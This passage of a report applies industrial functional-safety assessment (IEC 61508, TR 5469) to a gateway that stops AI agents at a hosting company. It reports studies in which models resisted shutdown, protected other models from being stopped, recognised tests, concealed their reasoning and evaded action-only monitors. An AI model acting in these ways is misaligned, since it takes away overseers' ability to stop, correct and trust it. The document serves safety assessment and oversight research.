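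| 3. Before first use | The halt takes 55 seconds with 20 agents but 140 seconds with all 500 | Engineers correct the program and repeat the test with the full fleet |
| 4. In operation | Duty engineers take nine minutes to decide, not three | The gateway stops the fleet after three minutes unless an engineer cancels |
| 5. After a change | The monitor misses many harmful updates by the new model | The company keeps the old model until the monitor passes its tests |

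Stage 1 works much as it does at the reactor. With helpers, the 500 agents become 2,000, and the ten minutes shrink to two and a half. Timing the halt would not have revealed this to the company, because the halt would still have taken one minute. Limiting the rate of updates at the gateway also keeps the calculation valid with a faster model. TR 5469 describes such limits as a way to keep AI within a safe range, but warns that overly simple limits can cancel out the benefit of using AI.

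Stages 2 and 3 also apply well to the gateway. TR 5469 recommends repeating an on-site test of a stopping function several times and analysing the results statistically, since a single fast stop could be luck. The monitor is harder to assess. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) considers it an open question how to verify and validate subsystems based on machine learning.

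Stage 4 has to come sooner than in a process plant. An owner who followed one recommendation for plants and waited five years would have used 60 versions of the model by then. A first assessment after three months would provide useful records of alerts, decisions and false alarms.

With the automatic stop in the table, a duty engineer who is asleep or undecided no longer prevents a shutdown, although one who wrongly cancels the stop still can. The arrangement also causes more unnecessary stops. The company should count these, because people tend to switch off a safety function that often interrupts their work.

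### Palisade Research's shutdown experiments

Assessing the disposition requires experiments on the model. The best-known come from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a design by Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade in which a model worked through a series of questions. Partway through, the model learned that requesting the next question would start a script that shut it down. A run counted as resistance if the model still answered later questions.

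In Palisade's first results, from May 2025, OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 runs despite an explicit instruction to allow it. With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could be from about 3% to 14%. In later experiments the rate depended heavily on the model and the wording, and reached 97% in the most extreme case.

According to BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, researchers at Google DeepMind argued that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than self-preservation did. The model was told to finish the questions and to allow a shutdown, but the instructions didn't make clear which took priority.

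Palisade then tested o3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4 with much clearer instructions. In one prompt, it told the model to allow the shutdown even if its task was unfinished, and to put this above any other instruction. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* reports that resistance fell, but that clearer wording "often does not eliminate it". Ambiguous instructions therefore explain part of the original result but probably not all of it.

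*Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds that most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. The paper also separates three claims that people easily run together:

- some leading models resist shutdown in some situations
- some future models will probably do so too, unless developers intervene substantially
- some future models will probably do so where their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

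Palisade's experiments support the first claim. The paper examines whether they are enough to support the third, which is a much larger step. The hosting company's assessor has to find out whether this version of the model, with this company's instructions, stops when it should, and needs none of the three claims to do so.

Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found that scheming or sabotage for self-preservation in newer models dropped to almost nothing when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. The team also found that businesses almost never use language that stresses it.

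A team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz found a different problem: models interfered with the shutdown of other models. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, protected a model with which it had a history of positive interaction. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told Fortune that these prompts did not emphasize the task. The finding is directly relevant to the monitor, which has to report other models so that the company can stop them. The assessor should test whether the monitor reports agents less often after working with them for a long time.

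The hosting company instructs its agents never to leave a server half updated. That is sensible for normal work, but it conflicts with an instruction to stop immediately. An assessor who tests the model with neutral prompts would miss the conflict. The company should state in its instructions that stopping comes first and that the gateway will repair any half-updated servers. The assessor should then test the model with those exact instructions.

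### How many clean tests a claim needs

Suppose a model ignores a stop with probability p, and the tests are independent of each other. The chance that it passes n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded. The formula gives the number of clean tests needed to reach the upper limit of each SIL band.

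| SIL | Upper limit of the PFD | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | About 30 |
| 2 | 0.01 | About 300 |
| 3 | 0.001 | About 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | About 30,000 |

These numbers only just reach each band. The hosting company's target for the whole function is 0.02, which is also SIL 1 but would need 150 clean tests. If one of 300 tests fails, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, and the company would need about 470 tests in total, with no second failure, to bring it back to 1%.

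If a company corrects whatever caused the failure, it should restart the count rather than repeat only that test, because the other 299 results came from a model or a set of instructions that no longer exists.

The reactor's owner can't wait for hundreds of real demands, but the hosting company can run tests quickly. If each test takes ten minutes and 500 copies of the model run at once, 30,000 tests take ten hours. An assessor may therefore see a large number of clean tests, and should first ask how much the tests differed from one another.

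Suppose the 300 tests for SIL 2 consist of ten situations, each repeated 30 times, and the model always behaves the same way in a given situation. The company then has only ten independent tests, so the upper bound is about 26% instead of 1%.

The tests also have to resemble real use. TR 5469 says that statistical limits on the errors of AI systems depend on the test data being sufficiently similar to the data in operation. It suggests including rare but serious events more often than they occur in practice. The hosting company would therefore test many stops in which the agents have already started to do harm, because the target applies to those stops.

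### If the model recognises the test

A valve behaves the same way whether or not an assessor is watching. As Apollo Research warns, a model may not.

Models could often tell tests from real use well before the current generation. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge records of tests and of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. This shows that a model can recognise tests when asked, but not that it does so unprompted or then behaves differently.

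Test recognition can greatly weaken the statistical evidence. If the model recognises 90% of the tests and always stops in those, only 300 of 3,000 clean tests provide evidence about real use, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1% instead of 0.1%. If it recognises every test, even a million clean results would not show how it behaves in real use.

The assessor usually doesn't know what share of the tests the model has recognised. The model's written reasoning may mention that a situation looks like a test, but this evidence is becoming less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 report on monitoring found that frontier models now solve more hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. A transcript that doesn't mention a test is therefore poor evidence that the model thought the situation was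 real.

The institute also found that recent models, when told to escape from weak simulated isolation, more often evaded a monitor that had access only to their actions. The hosting company's monitor has access to both the agents' commands and their reasoning. The company's assessor should also test the monitor with the reasoning hidden, to measure how much protection would remain if that reasoning became less informative.

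One partial solution is to stop real agents during real work. If the gateway picks ten agents a day at random and tells them to stop, the company collects about 300 results a month. The model can't recognise these situations as artificial, because the work is real and only the reason for the stop is a test. The drawback is that the tests interrupt ten updates a day.

But nearly all these agents will be doing harmless work, so the results provide little evidence about agents that have begun to do damage. The company can't let agents damage customers' servers just to collect data, so the assessor has to invent situations to test this. The more serious the situation, the more likely the model is to doubt that it's real.

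What happens after the tests therefore matters more. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, describes oversight as auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. When audits become less reliable, a company can compensate through monitoring and investigations only if they don't depend on the same visible reasoning as the audits.

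### What reopens the assessment

A new model version affects more than what the developer meant to improve. TR 5469 explains that training data added to reduce one risk can also affect the measures against other risks. An engineer can show that a change from 12 to 11 bar at the reactor does not affect the valve's closing time, but nobody can show in the same way that a model with better database skills still stops as before.

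The assessment plan should therefore list the likely changes in advance and say what each one reopens.

| Change | Gateway | Monitor | Model's disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Repeat the test with the full fleet | Repeat all tests on the new model's behaviour | Start the count again |
| New instructions for the agents | No new tests | Repeat a sample | Start the count again |
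| New permissions or tools | New hazard study | Add the new kinds of harm | Add tests with the new tools |
| Twice as many agents | New hazard study and full-fleet test | Test with the higher load | No new tests |
| New monitor | Test the connection | Start the count again | No new tests |

TR 5469 recommends such planning and calls it a model change protocol. According to IEC, the third edition of IEC 61508 adds requirements on regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that worked before. These tests suit the gateway well.

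Replacing the model every month prevents evidence about it from accumulating. If a real demand occurs once every two years, a given version has only about a 4% chance of being in use when one occurs. After ten years, the company might have seen five real demands, each with a different version and none with the version then in use.

If each monthly version had a 2% chance of a serious change in its disposition that the tests missed, there would be about a 22% chance of at least one such version in a year. Automated tests can run every month, but an outside assessor can't repeat a full assessment that often. The assessor could instead approve the test procedure once a year, receive every month's results, and come back when a result is unusual or the hazard study changes. The company should also have a contract that lets it keep the old version for a few weeks, so that it doesn't have to use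 the new model before knowing the result.

### Arguments for and against the transfer

Staging is the easiest part to defend. The company fixed the problem of the missing helper agents at stage 1 by adding one rule. If it had found the problem only after an incident, it could have lost thousands of servers. The company can assess the gateway in stages because its design may stay the same for years. The model never has a finished design, so there is no clear point at which stage 2 ends, and the company can assess it by version instead.

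The assessor's right of access matters even more for AI than for a reactor, because an assessor who sees only a demonstration could miss the helpers and the agents' permissions on the gateway machine. Developers' reasons for secrecy justify withholding information from the public but not from the assessor. If the developer still refuses access, the company can limit its claim to what the gateway achieves without the model's cooperation.

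Graded independence saves effort where little can go wrong. A company with three agents that sort invoices doesn't need an outside organisation to check its stop button. But the SIL depends on a demand rate that is mostly guesswork, and a guess that is too low reduces the independence required. IEC 61508's other scale, which uses only the possible harm, is the better choice until there are records of real demands.

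An assessor also needs the power to reject the arrangement. The owner of a process plant can overrule a rejection but would have trouble explaining that after an accident. A hosting company does not yet face a comparable expectation. It can create one by deciding before the assessment who may overrule the assessor and promising its customers that it will tell them if anyone does.

The most common objection to such an assessment is that no agreed standard exists. Because TS 22440 is unfinished and TR 5469 lacks sufficient methods for class III, an assessor can't certify that the model meets a SIL. But an assessor can judge whether the ten-minute limit follows from the hazard study and whether the gateway meets its part of that limit. A company that writes its own requirements might make them too easy, which is a reason to have an outsider examine them at stage 1, before anyone builds anything.

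The lack of failure data is more serious. For the gateway, the company can use failure rates for servers and networks and can test the whole stop every week. It has nothing similar for the model, and 3/n is no substitute if the tests don't resemble real use. Companies could pool their records of stops that failed or came too late, as plant operators do with valves, but each record would have to include the model version and the instructions. Even then, the data would mostly describe models no longer in use.

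Finally, few people outside the developers understand these models well, which limits assessment of the model's disposition more than assessment of the shutdown mechanism. A functional safety assessor with no experience of AI could still ask how many agents there are, what they can access and who decides whether to shut them down at night. To assess the model, the company could add someone from a group such as METR or Apollo Research to the team. There are too few such people to assess every company that uses agents, so they should concentrate on the developers, whose models many companies share.
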